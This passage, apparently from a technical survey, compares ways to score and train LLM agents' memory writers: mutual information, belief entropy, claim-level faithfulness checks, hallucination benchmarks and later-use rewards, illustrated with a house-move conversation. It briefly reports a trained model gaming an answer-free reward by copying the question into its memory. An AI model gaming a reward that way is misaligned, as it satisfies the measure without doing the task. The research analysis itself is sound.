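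*QuestEval* also gives more weight to questions that matter more in the source text. The weights could keep the allergy from being overlooked, but only if the weighting model rates it as important, and it is a passing remark in a conversation about moving house. *MemBuilder* and the recall questions of Fei and colleagues raise the same issue. Question-answering measures also take a lot of computation, according to the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021).

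### COSMIC: a limit on error for any later task

*COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for measuring mutual information when the later task is unknown. In its example, an adviser briefs a politician, and the briefing succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions as someone who had read all the source material.

The later task is to find some property $C$ of the source, such as its topic, from the summary alone. Let $P_e$ be the probability of a wrong answer. The result, in this section's notation, is

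$$R_C^{-1}\big(I(X;M)\big) \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1 - \kappa\, e^{I(X;M)}$$

The function $R_C^{-1}$ gives the lowest possible error rate for $C$ with a given amount of information. The constant $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the summary. Both limits fall or stay the same as mutual information grows, whatever the task. The proof assumes that the source fully determines the right answer and that the reader makes the best possible use of the summary. In the proof, $\kappa = e^{-H(X)}$, where $H(X)$ is the source's entropy, so the upper limit equals $1 - e^{-H(X \mid M)}$.

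The ten-bit source shows how little this guarantees. With four bits preserved, the upper limit on the error is $1 - 2^{-6}$, or about 98%, which is exactly the error rate for the hardest possible task, stating all ten facts correctly when six are guesses. For a yes/no question the lower limit is zero, since one bit would be enough to answer it. The theorem therefore allows any error from 0 to 98% on a question that a coin toss gets wrong 50% of the time, so it can't separate the good memories in the table above from the useless ones. Darrin and colleagues accept that limits covering every task are potentially loose.

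To compute a practical score, COSMIC converts each source and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and estimates the mutual information between the two sets of embeddings. This removes most of the effect of wording, as the view requires, but the estimates are no longer on the theorem's scale. For one summariser, the estimated uncertainty left after reading the summary is −14.6, which would give a maximum error far below zero in the formula. The estimates can only rank summarisers, so the case for COSMIC as a practical score depends on its correlations.

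To measure these, Darrin and colleagues ran existing classifiers on news articles and their summaries, and checked how often the two labels agreed. They also compared the embeddings of articles and summaries. The table shows how four scores correlate with these results. BERTScore matches words by meaning, and ROUGE-L here measures a summary's overlap with the source.

| Score | Sentiment | Emotion | Policy | Written by ChatGPT? | Similarity of embeddings |
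|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (COSMIC) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| BLANC | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

Mutual information predicts all four classification results moderately well, but BERTScore, which has no comparable theory behind it, does better on each. COSMIC's clear win is on embedding similarity, the test closest to how COSMIC itself works. The tasks are also unlike most uses of an agent's memory. A summary can preserve an article's sentiment without including any dates, but an agent that has lost the van's arrival time can't infer it from the sentiment of the conversation.

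COSMIC also gives each summariser a single score for a whole dataset. This is enough to compare two writers, but in this form a training program can't use it to decide which of two memory writes was better.

### Mutual information in systems of language models

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate mutual information in a way that does give each summary a score. They study systems in which a small model, the compressor, condenses a long text for a larger model to use. They take $N$ source texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and ask how much more probable a summary $z$ is given its own source $x_i$ than given a source picked at random:

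$$\log p(z \mid x_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z \mid x_l)\Big)$$

The estimate is the average over many summaries. In effect, it tests whether the summary identifies its source among $N$ candidates, and it can't exceed $\log N$. Once a note contains enough to identify the conversation, further facts hardly raise the score. "The family moves to Leeds on 3 March" might be enough to pick out the house-move session from a hundred unrelated ones, and adding the allergy would then raise the score by almost nothing. In experiments by He and colleagues, the estimate reached its maximum mainly on collections of very different documents, which fits this explanation.

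Their results still support the measure. A compressor with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as a version with 1.5 billion, and its summaries carried about 5.5 times as much information per token. On web pages, mutual information had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, so more informative summaries went with better predictions. But much of this evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, and larger models tend to be better at most things. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raising a given model's mutual information would make its summaries more useful. In over a third of the compressors' errors, the summary contained a wrong answer rather than leaving the answer out.

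He and colleagues show their compressors the question before the summary is written, although they call the measure task-agnostic. They estimate $I(X;Z \mid Q)$, the information about the source in a summary written for question $Q$. The question already specifies which of the ten bits to keep.

### Belief entropy

An agent in the middle of a task has a clearer idea of what it will need. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, score a memory $M$ by how much uncertainty it leaves about the *task state* $s$, meaning what the agent has established so far and what it still has to find out. The aim is to minimise $H(s \mid M)$, which for a fixed task is the same as maximising the mutual information between memory and task state.

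Nobody can observe the task state directly, so Liu and colleagues measure a substitute that they call *belief entropy*. After each memory update, the training program shows the model the memory and the task, then asks about the current progress and what information the model still needs. The program averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of its most likely reply. A clear memory should make the reply easy to predict. Some of the uncertainty comes from the many ways to phrase a reply, and the method assumes that this part is about the same for every memory.

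The score needs no answer key, and it tracked success before any training. Liu and colleagues tested it on the same kind of long-document questions as *MemTrain*. Belief entropy fell during successful attempts and stayed level or rose in most failed ones, and the size of the fall correlated with accuracy at 0.68.

They then trained a model of 7 billion parameters on belief entropy together with the final result of each task, and compared this with other extra rewards on documents of 56,000 tokens:

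| Extra reward, added to the final result | Strength of correlation with accuracy | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.47 |
| Certainty about the final answer | 0.54 | 78.17 |
| Memory length | 0.22 | 79.84 |
| Certainty on a random question | 0.31 | 80.05 |
| Certainty about what is missing | 0.62 | 82.02 |
| Belief entropy (progress and what is missing) | 0.68 | 82.98 |

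Across documents from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, the average rose from 78.91% to 81.17%. In a simulated online shop, where the agent must search and click, the average reward rose from 70.87 to 77.25. The gains on documents are small and are reported without any measure of spread, but they appear at most of the document lengths.

Certainty about the final answer correlated fairly strongly with accuracy, yet rewarding it made the agent worse than giving no extra reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages the model to become confident before it has enough evidence. A score can therefore predict success well in untrained behaviour and still be a poor target for training.

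Belief entropy needs no labels, but it does depend on the task. The writer knows the question from the start, and so does the model that reports on progress. The user planning a house move has set no task for the next session, so there would be no progress to ask about. The reward also includes the final result, which contributes up to 1, while belief entropy contributes at most 0.25. The program computes belief entropy immediately, but each memory write gets credit averaged over all the remaining steps of the task, so the writer can gain from a note's effect on later notes.

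Belief entropy also doesn't compare the memory with its source, so a memory with a clear but false account of the task can produce a confident reply and a good score. Liu and colleagues keep the final result in the reward partly to reduce this risk.

### Rewarding information at every update

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, do compare each update with its source. Their agent reads a scientific paper in chunks of 500 tokens and keeps a memory of at most 500 tokens, from which another model then answers multiple-choice questions. One of their two information rewards estimates the mutual information between the new memory and what the writer had in front of it, namely the old memory and the latest chunk. For each token of the new memory, a model $q$ compares how probable the token is with and without this material $h$:

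$$\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(m_i \mid m_{<i}, h) - \log q(m_i \mid m_{<i})\Big]$$

Jeong and colleagues chose this direction because a reconstruction score can miss an invented sentence. The invented permission in Note C is no more probable given the conversation than without it, so it lowers this average.

Their other information reward measures how well the memory predicts answers that a model wrote in advance, which makes it a measure of later use. They tested both together, with and without a reward for the final result. The accuracy score counts a correct answer as 1, an admission of insufficient information as 0 and a wrong answer as −1/3, and the table gives it as a percentage:

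| Training | Accuracy score | Supported claims in the final memory |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 31.30 | 33.0 |
| Final result only | 54.44 | 47.3 |
| Both information rewards only | 50.30 | 63.4 |
| All three, with the information rewards fading out | 66.39 | 54.0 |

The information rewards alone produced the fullest memories. Memories from training on the final result held about a quarter fewer supported claims but were more useful. As in the ten-bit example, which facts the memory held mattered more than how many. If anything, the comparison favors information preservation, because one of the information rewards already used the target answers. The combined result shows that information rewards can still help early in training, when the final result gives the writer little guidance.

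In a further test, the model wrote eight versions of each update and was trained to imitate the one with the highest information score. It scored 29.05, no better than with instructions alone. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to judging each update by itself, without considering the space that later chunks will need.

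## Faithfulness: a good memory says nothing its source does not support

An agent can ask the user for a fact missing from its store, such as the van's arrival time, but it has no reason to ask about an invented one. Note C, for example, wrongly records that the user lets the agent book services without asking, so the agent will treat that permission as settled in every session in which it reads the note. People who put faithfulness first argue that keeping invented facts out of the store matters more than making it complete.

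The argument for requiring faithfulness rests on what a system can know when it writes a memory. Any score that rewards keeping the right facts depends on a guess about later requests, but whether the user gave a permission is a question about text the system already has. A system can also be faithful under a length limit. If the source contains ten facts and the store has room for only four, the system must drop six, but the source can still support all four entries. It is therefore reasonable to require a perfect score for faithfulness but not for coverage.

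Checking a memory entry also takes little work relative to its benefit. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes memory extraction as "write-once, read-many", meaning that a system checks an entry once, usually in the background, and every later session that reads the entry benefits. The paper's system, ProMem, tests each new entry against the conversation and corrects or drops whatever the conversation doesn't support. Removing this check raised the share of later questions that the agent answered with false information from 17.4% to 21.4%, and lowered the share it answered correctly from 63.4% to 60.4%. The agent was slightly more likely to lack an answer with the check (19.1% of questions) than without it (18.3%). The paper gives no measure of spread, so these results are only modest evidence that checking helps.

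### Checking a note claim by claim

The usual check comes from research on summaries, since a summariser that invents a detail makes the same mistake as the writer of Note C. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself.
2. For each claim, find the part of the source that bears on it.
3. Decide whether that part entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. This is the job of an *entailment model*, a classifier trained on pairs of sentences with these three labels, or of a large language model with written instructions.
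4. Divide the number of entailed claims by the total.

Let $C(M)$ be the claims in the memory and $K(S)$ the facts in the source, and let $\models$ stand for "entails". Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|\{c \in C(M) : S \models c\}|}{|C(M)|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|\{k \in K(S) : M \models k\}|}{|K(S)|}$$

Faithfulness starts from the note and looks for each claim in the source. Coverage starts from the source and looks for each fact in the note. For the house-move session, the scores are:

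| Note | Claims that the source supports | Facts that the note covers |
|---|---|---|
| A: date, van, flat, piano | 4/4 | 4/10 |
| B: allergy, night shifts, written summaries, cat | 4/4 | 4/10 |
| C: date, van, flat, invented permission | 3/4 | 3/10 |

Notes A and B tie on both scores, as they do under a reconstruction loss. Note C has lower coverage only because the invented permission takes up an entry. If the store had room for a fifth entry, a note with facts 1 to 4 and the permission would match Note A on coverage, and only its faithfulness score, 4/5, would be lower. Faithfulness isn't enough on its own either, because a note with one true fact gets a perfect score, as it does from QAGS, and an empty note contains nothing false.

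The score also depends on how finely the first step splits the text. "The family moves to Leeds on 3 March" can count as one claim or as two, a place and a date. The entry about the flat can also be split in two, the floor it is on and the lack of a lift. With the finer split, Note C has five supported claims out of six, so its score rises from 75% to 83% although the text is the same. This matters little when a developer compares notes split by the same program, but it makes scores from different systems hard to compare.

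ProMem applies the steps in a running system. It matches each entry to the most relevant turn of the conversation and runs an entailment model on the pair. Entries that pass go into the store whole. ProMem splits the others into single facts and tests each fact against the same turn, so that one unsupported detail doesn't cause the whole entry to be rejected. A language model then corrects or deletes each fact that fails.

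Checking an entry against a single turn can reject a correct entry. Yang, Sun and colleagues give an example in which a user talks about extreme sports and later refers to them as "these activities". An entry that correctly names extreme sports may fail against the later turn, because that turn doesn't say what the activities are. The language model that makes the final decision is given only the same turn. This kind of check is therefore most likely to reject correct entries that combine information from several places, which are often the entries that took the most work to write.

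### How often the checkers are right

Early checkers struggled with whole documents. FactCC (Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a classifier trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names and numbers or added negations. SummaC (Laban and colleagues, 2022) went back to ordinary entailment models, which had done badly on summaries largely because they had learned from pairs of sentences. It therefore compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and combines the results. AlignScore (Zha and colleagues, 2023) is a fairly small model trained on data from several language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used training examples generated by GPT-4, including claims whose support is spread over several sentences.

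The common measure of a checker is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. SummaC reached about 74% on its collection of summarisation datasets. MiniCheck and GPT-4 both scored about 75% on a newer and broader benchmark, and a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck, later reached about 77%.

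Faulty labels account for part of the remaining gap. Seo and colleagues reported in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) that about 16% of the examples they collected from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of models. They also found that general frontier models did as well as any checker when given a few worked examples. The strongest models of 2026 may well score above the high seventies, but the published figures don't show by how much.

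Suppose that a writer produces 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and that a checker is right 75% of the time on both kinds:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 supported claims | 675 | 225 |
| 100 unsupported claims | 25 | 75 |

The share of invented claims in the store falls from 10% to about 3.6%, but the system throws away a quarter of its true claims, and three out of four rejections are mistakes. Conversation notes are probably easier to check than benchmark examples. ProMem's check flagged 108 of the 1,284 items GPT-4o-mini extracted (8.4%) as hallucinations, and 15.8% of those extracted by a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. At those rates, it can't have rejected anywhere near a quarter of the true items.

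Memory systems don't always use the best checker available. ProMem's entailment model is RoBERTa-large, an architecture from 2019, with a language model as backup.

### Separate scores for omission and invention

A benchmark for memory needs to check both whether a system stores the information it should and whether the source supports what it stores. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores these separately. It contains generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, with about 15,000 reference memories that a good system should hold. Human annotators reviewed 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct. A memory system reads the sessions in order, and after each one GPT-4o scores what the system has extracted.

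To find omissions, the judge looks for each reference memory among the extracted ones and gives full, half or no credit, ignoring any extra memories. *Memory recall* is the share of reference memories that the system extracted correctly, and *weighted recall* gives more weight to the important ones. To find inventions, the judge splits each extracted memory into single facts and checks them against the dialogue and the reference list. A memory can't get full credit if any of its facts fails. *Memory accuracy* is the average credit across all extracted memories.

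*Target precision* is the same average over a smaller set, the extracted memories whose topics all appear in the reference list. The headline F1 score combines recall $R$ with target precision $P$:

$$F1 = \frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

Applied to the house-move notes, with the ten facts as the reference list, the metrics come out as follows:

| Metric | Note A | Note C |
|---|---|---|
| Memory recall | 4/10 | 3/10 |
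| Memory accuracy | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Target precision | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

None of the ten facts concerns booking permissions, so target precision does not count Note C's invention. The note's F1 score is lower only because it holds one fact fewer. A note with only facts 1, 2 and 3 would also score 0.46. F1 therefore falls when a note gives a wrong value for a known topic, such as the wrong moving date, but not when it invents something about a topic the user never discussed. Memory accuracy falls in both cases. One commercial system scored 92% on target precision but 32% on memory accuracy.

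This may explain a puzzle in ProMem's results. Removing its check lowered what Yang, Sun and colleagues call memory accuracy by only 1.3 points but raised false answers by four points. The "accuracy" figures they quote for other systems are HaluMem's target precision. If their own figure is the same metric, it would miss invented memories on new topics, which the check may well have been removing.

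HaluMem also tests whether a system stores *distractors*, which are false memories that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant recalls the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark, when the friends are Linda and Joseph. *False memory resistance* is the share of distractors that a system leaves out of its store. The benchmark needs this extra metric because its instructions for judging memory accuracy don't separate the user's words from the assistant's. A plain entailment check could pass a distractor, since the statement does appear in the transcript. A verifier that compares a note with a transcript therefore has to know which claims each speaker's words can support. Note C, for example, would be harder to catch if the assistant had said during the session that it could book without asking, and the user had moved on to the piano without responding.

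### Training a writer on a verifier's score

HaluMem's metrics need a list of reference memories, which a developer doesn't have for ordinary conversations. TrustMem, a system that Yang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses a verifier that doesn't need such a list, and trains the memory writer with the verifier's score.

The unit that it scores is a single change to the store:

$$z_t = (c_t, M_{t-1}, a_t, M_t)$$

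Here $c_t$ is the latest chunk of text, $M_{t-1}$ is the store before the change, $a_t$ is the writer's edits, and $M_t$ is the store afterwards. The writer can add, revise or remove an entry, or do nothing. An ordinary program carries out the edits, so the same edits to the same store always produce the same result.

The verifier is a language model that training doesn't change. To save space, it sees the chunk, the edits and only those entries that the edits touch or retrieve. It has three questions to answer:

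- **Coverage:** does the new store keep the important information from the chunk?
- **Preservation:** has the writer deleted or distorted anything valid that was already in the store?
- **Faithfulness:** does the chunk or the old store support everything that the writer added or changed?

It returns a yes or no for each question, a short explanation and one score $v_t$ between 0 and 1. Compression and merging are allowed, and doing nothing can earn a good score if the store already holds the information.

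Two features of this design weaken its check on faithfulness. First, the verifier gives the overall score itself, and the paper has no formula linking that score to the three answers. A note that invents a fact could therefore outrank one that invents nothing, because it keeps more of the source's facts. Second, the old store counts as evidence, so if the verifier misses the false permission once, the store will support every later write that repeats it.

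The score then enters a reward for each update, together with four other terms:

$$R_t = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the average score on questions that another model answers from the finished store. It is therefore a delayed score in this report's terms, and every update in a run receives the same value. $R_{\text{act}}$ rewards edits that the program can carry out, $R_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's score, $R_{\text{type}}$ rewards specific, non-empty content, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ rewards a store that is short relative to the text.

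The reward weights the task much more heavily than the verifier. The worst possible verifier score lowers an update's reward by only 0.1 compared with the best, so a false entry that raised the final task score by more than 0.1 would still increase the total reward. The verifier has more influence when the task scores are equal. Training runs eight attempts at each text, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts answer the final questions equally well, and the verifier gives four of them 0.9 and the others 0.5. The rewards differ by only 0.04, but after the division the better attempts get +1 and the worse ones −1. If half the attempts had instead failed the task completely, the same verifier gap would amount to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The verifier thus provides a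 signal when the task reward gives none, and that missing signal was one of the main difficulties with delayed scores.

The *ranking loss* uses the verifier a second time. At each chunk, the training program takes the candidate edits with the highest and lowest verifier scores, provided that the scores differ by more than 0.15. If $o^+$ and $o^-$ are these two sets of edits and $p$ is the prompt that both answer, the model's current preference between them is

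$$\Delta_\theta = \ell_\theta(o^+ \mid p) - \ell_\theta(o^- \mid p)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token, so that neither set of edits gains from being short. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(0.1\,[\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same preference in a frozen reference model. The loss falls as the trained model favours the better edits more strongly than the reference model does. It enters the training objective with a weight of 0.05. A verifier that is consistently too generous does little harm here, because it raises both candidates' scores.

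Yang and colleagues state that both candidates start from the same store, but don't explain how this stays true after the first chunk, the problem *Memory-R2* identified.

### What TrustMem's ablation can show

Yang and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters on 562 examples and tested it on 463 others. The tests cover answering questions from stored text, learning to classify new items from labelled examples, and summarising books. Scores run from 0 to 100:

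| Training | Questions | Learning from examples | Books | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TrustMem | 76.4 | 70.1 | 22.6 | 66.3 |
| Verifier score as reward, no ranking loss | 75.8 | 57.6 | 21.5 | 60.3 |
| No verifier reward | 72.1 | 58.3 | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| No reward for a short store | 71.1 | 66.9 | 18.8 | 61.8 |
| No reward for valid edits | 67.4 | 52.6 | 15.9 | 54.0 |

The verifier adds up to 7.6 points overall, raising the score from 58.7 to 66.3. The paper doesn't say whether the run without the verifier reward kept the ranking loss, so it is unclear how much each of the verifier's two uses contributed. If that run dropped both, adding the verifier's score to the reward gained 1.6 points and the ranking loss gained another 6.0. If it kept the ranking loss, each use gained little alone but the two together gained a lot. Six points is a large gain from a loss with such a small weight,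 and the table gives only one figure per condition, with no measure of spread.

Every run in the table includes the task reward at full weight, so the results don't show what a writer would learn from the verifier's score alone.

The ablation is also weak evidence for faithfulness. Most of the gain comes from learning from examples, where the writer has to save the examples together with their labels, and a writer that drops the labels fails for lack of coverage. In the same tests, a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, found a major omission in 8.08% of TrustMem's updates, a corrupted fact in 0.14% and an invention in 0.01%. Yang and colleagues report that TrustMem halved the invention rate of the best earlier system, so the earlier rate was about 0.02%. Inventions that rare can't account for a gain of several points. The judge counted only errors that would plausibly harm later answers, which partly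 explains why its rate is so far below the 8.4% that ProMem's check found among single facts. Measuring what the faithfulness question contributes would require training with each of the verifier's three questions removed in turn, and Yang and colleagues report no such run.

### Entries written from other entries

Memory systems also write new notes from their existing ones, when they condense a store or draw conclusions from it. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses different checks for two such operations, depending on whether the original entries are kept.

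Their *digest* operation leaves the originals in place. A model reads the entries from one session and writes new ones, each a short factual sentence, including facts that connect several entries, such as who gave what to whom. Two judges then compare the digest with the entries. The first is told to check only for hallucination, so the digest may leave things out, but the entries must state or directly imply everything in it. The second is told to look for a fabrication. The system stores the digest only if both judges call it faithful. In one case, a digest presented a stray mention of a painting as a separate fact. The first judge accepted the digest but the second rejected it, so the system did not store it.

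The *merge* operation replaces several entries with one shorter entry, so the main risk is losing facts. Three judges check whether the merged entry has dropped any name, number, date or relation, and at least two must find nothing missing. The merged entry must also keep enough of the original vocabulary for a search to find it, and be at least a tenth shorter than the originals combined. A different model later audited 100 merges that had passed and found no lost facts, compared with 18 losses in 100 merges made without the checks. None of the judges' prompts covers additions, so a merged entry that kept every fact but added an invented one could pass if it met the length limit.

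The digest check has had less testing. Anand and colleagues leave the operation out of their main method, and their results for it measure the accuracy of later answers on one conversation, not how many fabrications the two judges miss. As in TrustMem, the judges check the digest against the system's own store, so a digest that restates a false entry passes both.

Requiring two judges to agree lets fewer fabrications through but rejects more good digests. If each judge were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, only one fabrication in 16 would get past both, but they would reject seven good digests in 16. Their mistakes are probably not fully independent, because both judges are the same model with different instructions. Wrongly rejecting a digest does little harm, since the original entries are still in the store. But when a session ends and the conversation disappears,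 a strict verifier that keeps fabrications out of the notes also permanently loses some true facts.

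## Later use: a good memory is one that helps in a later session

Notes A and B get about the same scores for reconstruction, coverage and faithfulness, but only Note B helps with a birthday cake. People who judge a memory by later use conclude that these scores leave out whether a note will help later. In their view, an agent keeps notes to do better in later sessions, so developers should train the writer on how well those sessions go.

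Agents also use very little of what they store. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) tracked the entries that several memory systems supplied to an agent. On average, 71.5–98.6% of them were irrelevant to the stretch of work in which they arrived, and the agent acted on only 0.40–4.08%. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied groups of cooperating agents, the most-used tenth of the memories accounted for 21.1–62.0% of all the times the system supplied one. A better search would reduce some of this waste by delivering fewer irrelevant entries. But if so few entries matter, scoring every fact equally would fill most of a small store with facts that nobody will need.

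A writer can't tell from the source which few details a later session will need. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) analyzes a history of $n$ independent yes/no facts, where a later question asks for one of them. A writer that must never fail has to store all $n$ bits if it writes before seeing the question, but only one bit, the answer, if it writes afterward. According to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), later questions often concern details that looked minor at the time, such as exact values, units and rejected options.

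A writer trained on later success doesn't see the question either, but it has practised on many other questions. In the ten-fact example, if later questions are only about two of the facts, a writer that picks four facts at random averages 0.7, while one that has learned which two matter scores 1.0. The trained writer loses any guarantee on the questions it has learned to ignore.

### Training on the final answers

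Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach on practical grounds in *Mem-α*. Teaching a model to write memories by example requires examples of good memory writing, and even GPT-4o often chose the wrong memory operation. Since the researchers "cannot obtain reliable supervision signals from any existing model", they optimise later performance directly.

Their writer reads a long history chunk by chunk and maintains a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. After the last chunk, a fixed search picks entries from the store and a frozen model uses them to answer questions about the whole history. The reward for the writer's action at chunk $t$ is

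$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

Here $r_1$ is the score on the final questions and $r_3$ rewards a short store. Both are the same for every action in the run. For each action, $r_{2,t}$ is the share of its operations that execute correctly, and $r_{4,t}$ is the share that another language model judges valid.

Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven datasets from 0.39 to 0.62. GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model, scored 0.52 with the same memory tools. (The paper reports 0.642 for the trained model, but its seven scores average 0.619.) When Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, the average fell to 0.54. Nearly half of that drop came from one test, which asks the agent to classify questions from labelled examples.

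The ablation complicates the argument for the method, because the term that proved so important is an existing model's judgement, made without waiting for any answer. Perhaps existing models can recognise a bad operation but can't show a writer what the best memory looks like. That would justify some immediate supervision alongside the delayed kind, which is also how Yang and colleagues use their verifier.

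### Moving the reward closer to the write

Later work in this camp keeps the goal and tries to shorten the wait. Shen and colleagues, whose MemBuilder asks questions right after each session, criticise systems that rely on instructions alone for running in an "open loop", with no feedback on whether their memories help. MemBuilder's reward for a session is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}] \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(q_j)]\Big) \cdot (1 - \lambda \ell)$$

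The first factor is zero if the writer's output is malformed. The middle factor is the share of the session's $J = 5$ questions answered correctly. The last factor shrinks the reward when the notes are much longer or shorter than an expert model's. The training set has 12,000 questions for about 2,400 sessions. In a human check of 100, 92% of the answers were correct.

Shen and colleagues then gave the task reward in only some of the sessions. With a reward in one session out of eight, accuracy on questions about long conversations was 80.92%, slightly below the 81.74% the model had reached by imitating the expert, before any reinforcement learning. With rewards in every session, accuracy was 84.23%, about two and a half points above imitation alone.

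Which note earns the highest reward depends on the questions. Suppose the five questions about the house-move session concern facts 1 to 5. Note A then scores 0.8, Note C 0.6 and Note B 0.2. If the questions concern facts 5 to 9, Note B scores 0.8 and the other two score 0.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, replace the questions with a measure of how strongly the memory supports the known answer. Their agent reads a long document in chunks to answer a question $x$ whose correct answer is $y^*$. The reward for its final memory $M$ is

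$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big[\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x, M) - \log P_\theta(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)\Big]$$

The gain is the average increase, per token of the answer, in the log-probability the model gives the correct answer when it has the memory. For a one-token answer whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the gain is only 0.13. Because gains differ so much between easy and hard questions, Han and colleagues standardise them within each group of attempts. They also give the reward only to attempts that ended in a correct answer, since training collapsed when failed attempts received it too.

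A small model trained with this reward reached 12.8% accuracy on questions about long chat histories, compared with 10.0% when trained on the final answer alone. Both figures are very low, and each comes from a single training set of 512 examples. A variant that needed no answer key rewarded memories that made the *question* easier to predict. The model soon learned to copy the question into its memory, and accuracy fell to 8.0%.

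Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, give a reward at every update. Let $\text{recall}(y, m)$ be the share of the words in answer $y$ that appear in memory $m$, and $Y$ the set of acceptable answers. The reward for update $t$ is

$$r_{\text{memory},t} = \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(y, m_t) - \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(y, m_{t-1})$$

The formula scores each update immediately by how much it raises or lowers the memory's recall of the answer's words. If the memory starts empty, these scores add up to the recall of the final memory, which divides the final score among the updates.

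It gives no reward for facts that lead to the answer without containing it. In the earlier question about where the director of *Big Stone Gap* lives, an update that records "Greenwich Village" gets the full reward, but one that records who directed the film gets none, even though both facts are equally necessary. This may be why the step rewards help only when their weight is small. On the longest documents, accuracy was 63.3% with the final answer as the only signal, 66.1% when the final answer had 80% of the weight, and 52.0% when it had 20%.

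Each of these rewards is denser or earlier than a single final score, but none is task-agnostic, because the formulas all contain a question, an answer or both:

| Reward | When it is available | What it needs beyond source and memory | Does the writer see the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | After the whole history | Questions and answers | No |
| Shen and colleagues | After each session | Questions and answers | No |
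| Han and colleagues | After the whole document | The question and its answer | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | After each update | The answer | Yes |

The last column shows a limit on how far the results carry over. An agent that knows the question while it reads faces the one-bit problem, but an assistant taking notes for an unknown future session faces a problem closer to the $n$-bit one.

### What the later-use camp concedes

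The most detailed criticism of final-answer rewards comes from Fei and colleagues, who also insist on measuring memory by later answers. A shared final score leaves most writes with no evidence of their own, and it also credits whatever else happened in a successful run. Suppose one attempt at the house-move session produces Note C, another produces Note B, and the only test question asks when the van arrives. The first attempt gets 1 for every entry, including the invented permission, and the second gets 0 for four true entries, so training would favour the worse note.

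They add that if developers train the answering model together with the writer, the answering model can improve and raise the score while the store remains incomplete. They therefore freeze the answering and judging models, so that only the store can change the result.

Their own reward for the writes at chunk $t$ is

$$s[t] = \text{prm}[t] + 2\,\text{orm}[t] - 0.3\,\text{pen}[t]$$

The first term is the average score on questions about that chunk. The middle term covers questions that draw on several chunks. For each question, the judge receives the facts from each chunk and scores, chunk by chunk, how much of them the answer recovered. If an answer uses the fact from chunk 4 and misses the one from chunk 1, only chunk 4 gets credit. The last term is a penalty for making the store grow too fast.

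The full formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$ that would credit earlier writes with later chunks' recall scores. Fei and colleagues set it to zero because those scores would be noisy, and rely on the middle term to credit long-range use. They acknowledge that recovering a chunk's facts doesn't prove that a particular write caused the answer. Their 30-billion-parameter writer averaged 55.49% across four memory frameworks, against 47.66% before training and 54.62% for Claude Opus 5. They ran no ablations, so the results don't show which parts of the reward produced the gain.

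Other methods look for causes more directly. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records which entries a later answer retrieves and cites, then deletes entries to test whether the answer depended on them. This comes closer to showing that an entry mattered, but when two entries hold the same fact, deleting either one alone changes nothing. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a separate model to reward each step, which requires someone to mark the passages that contain the evidence.

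### The reply from the immediate side

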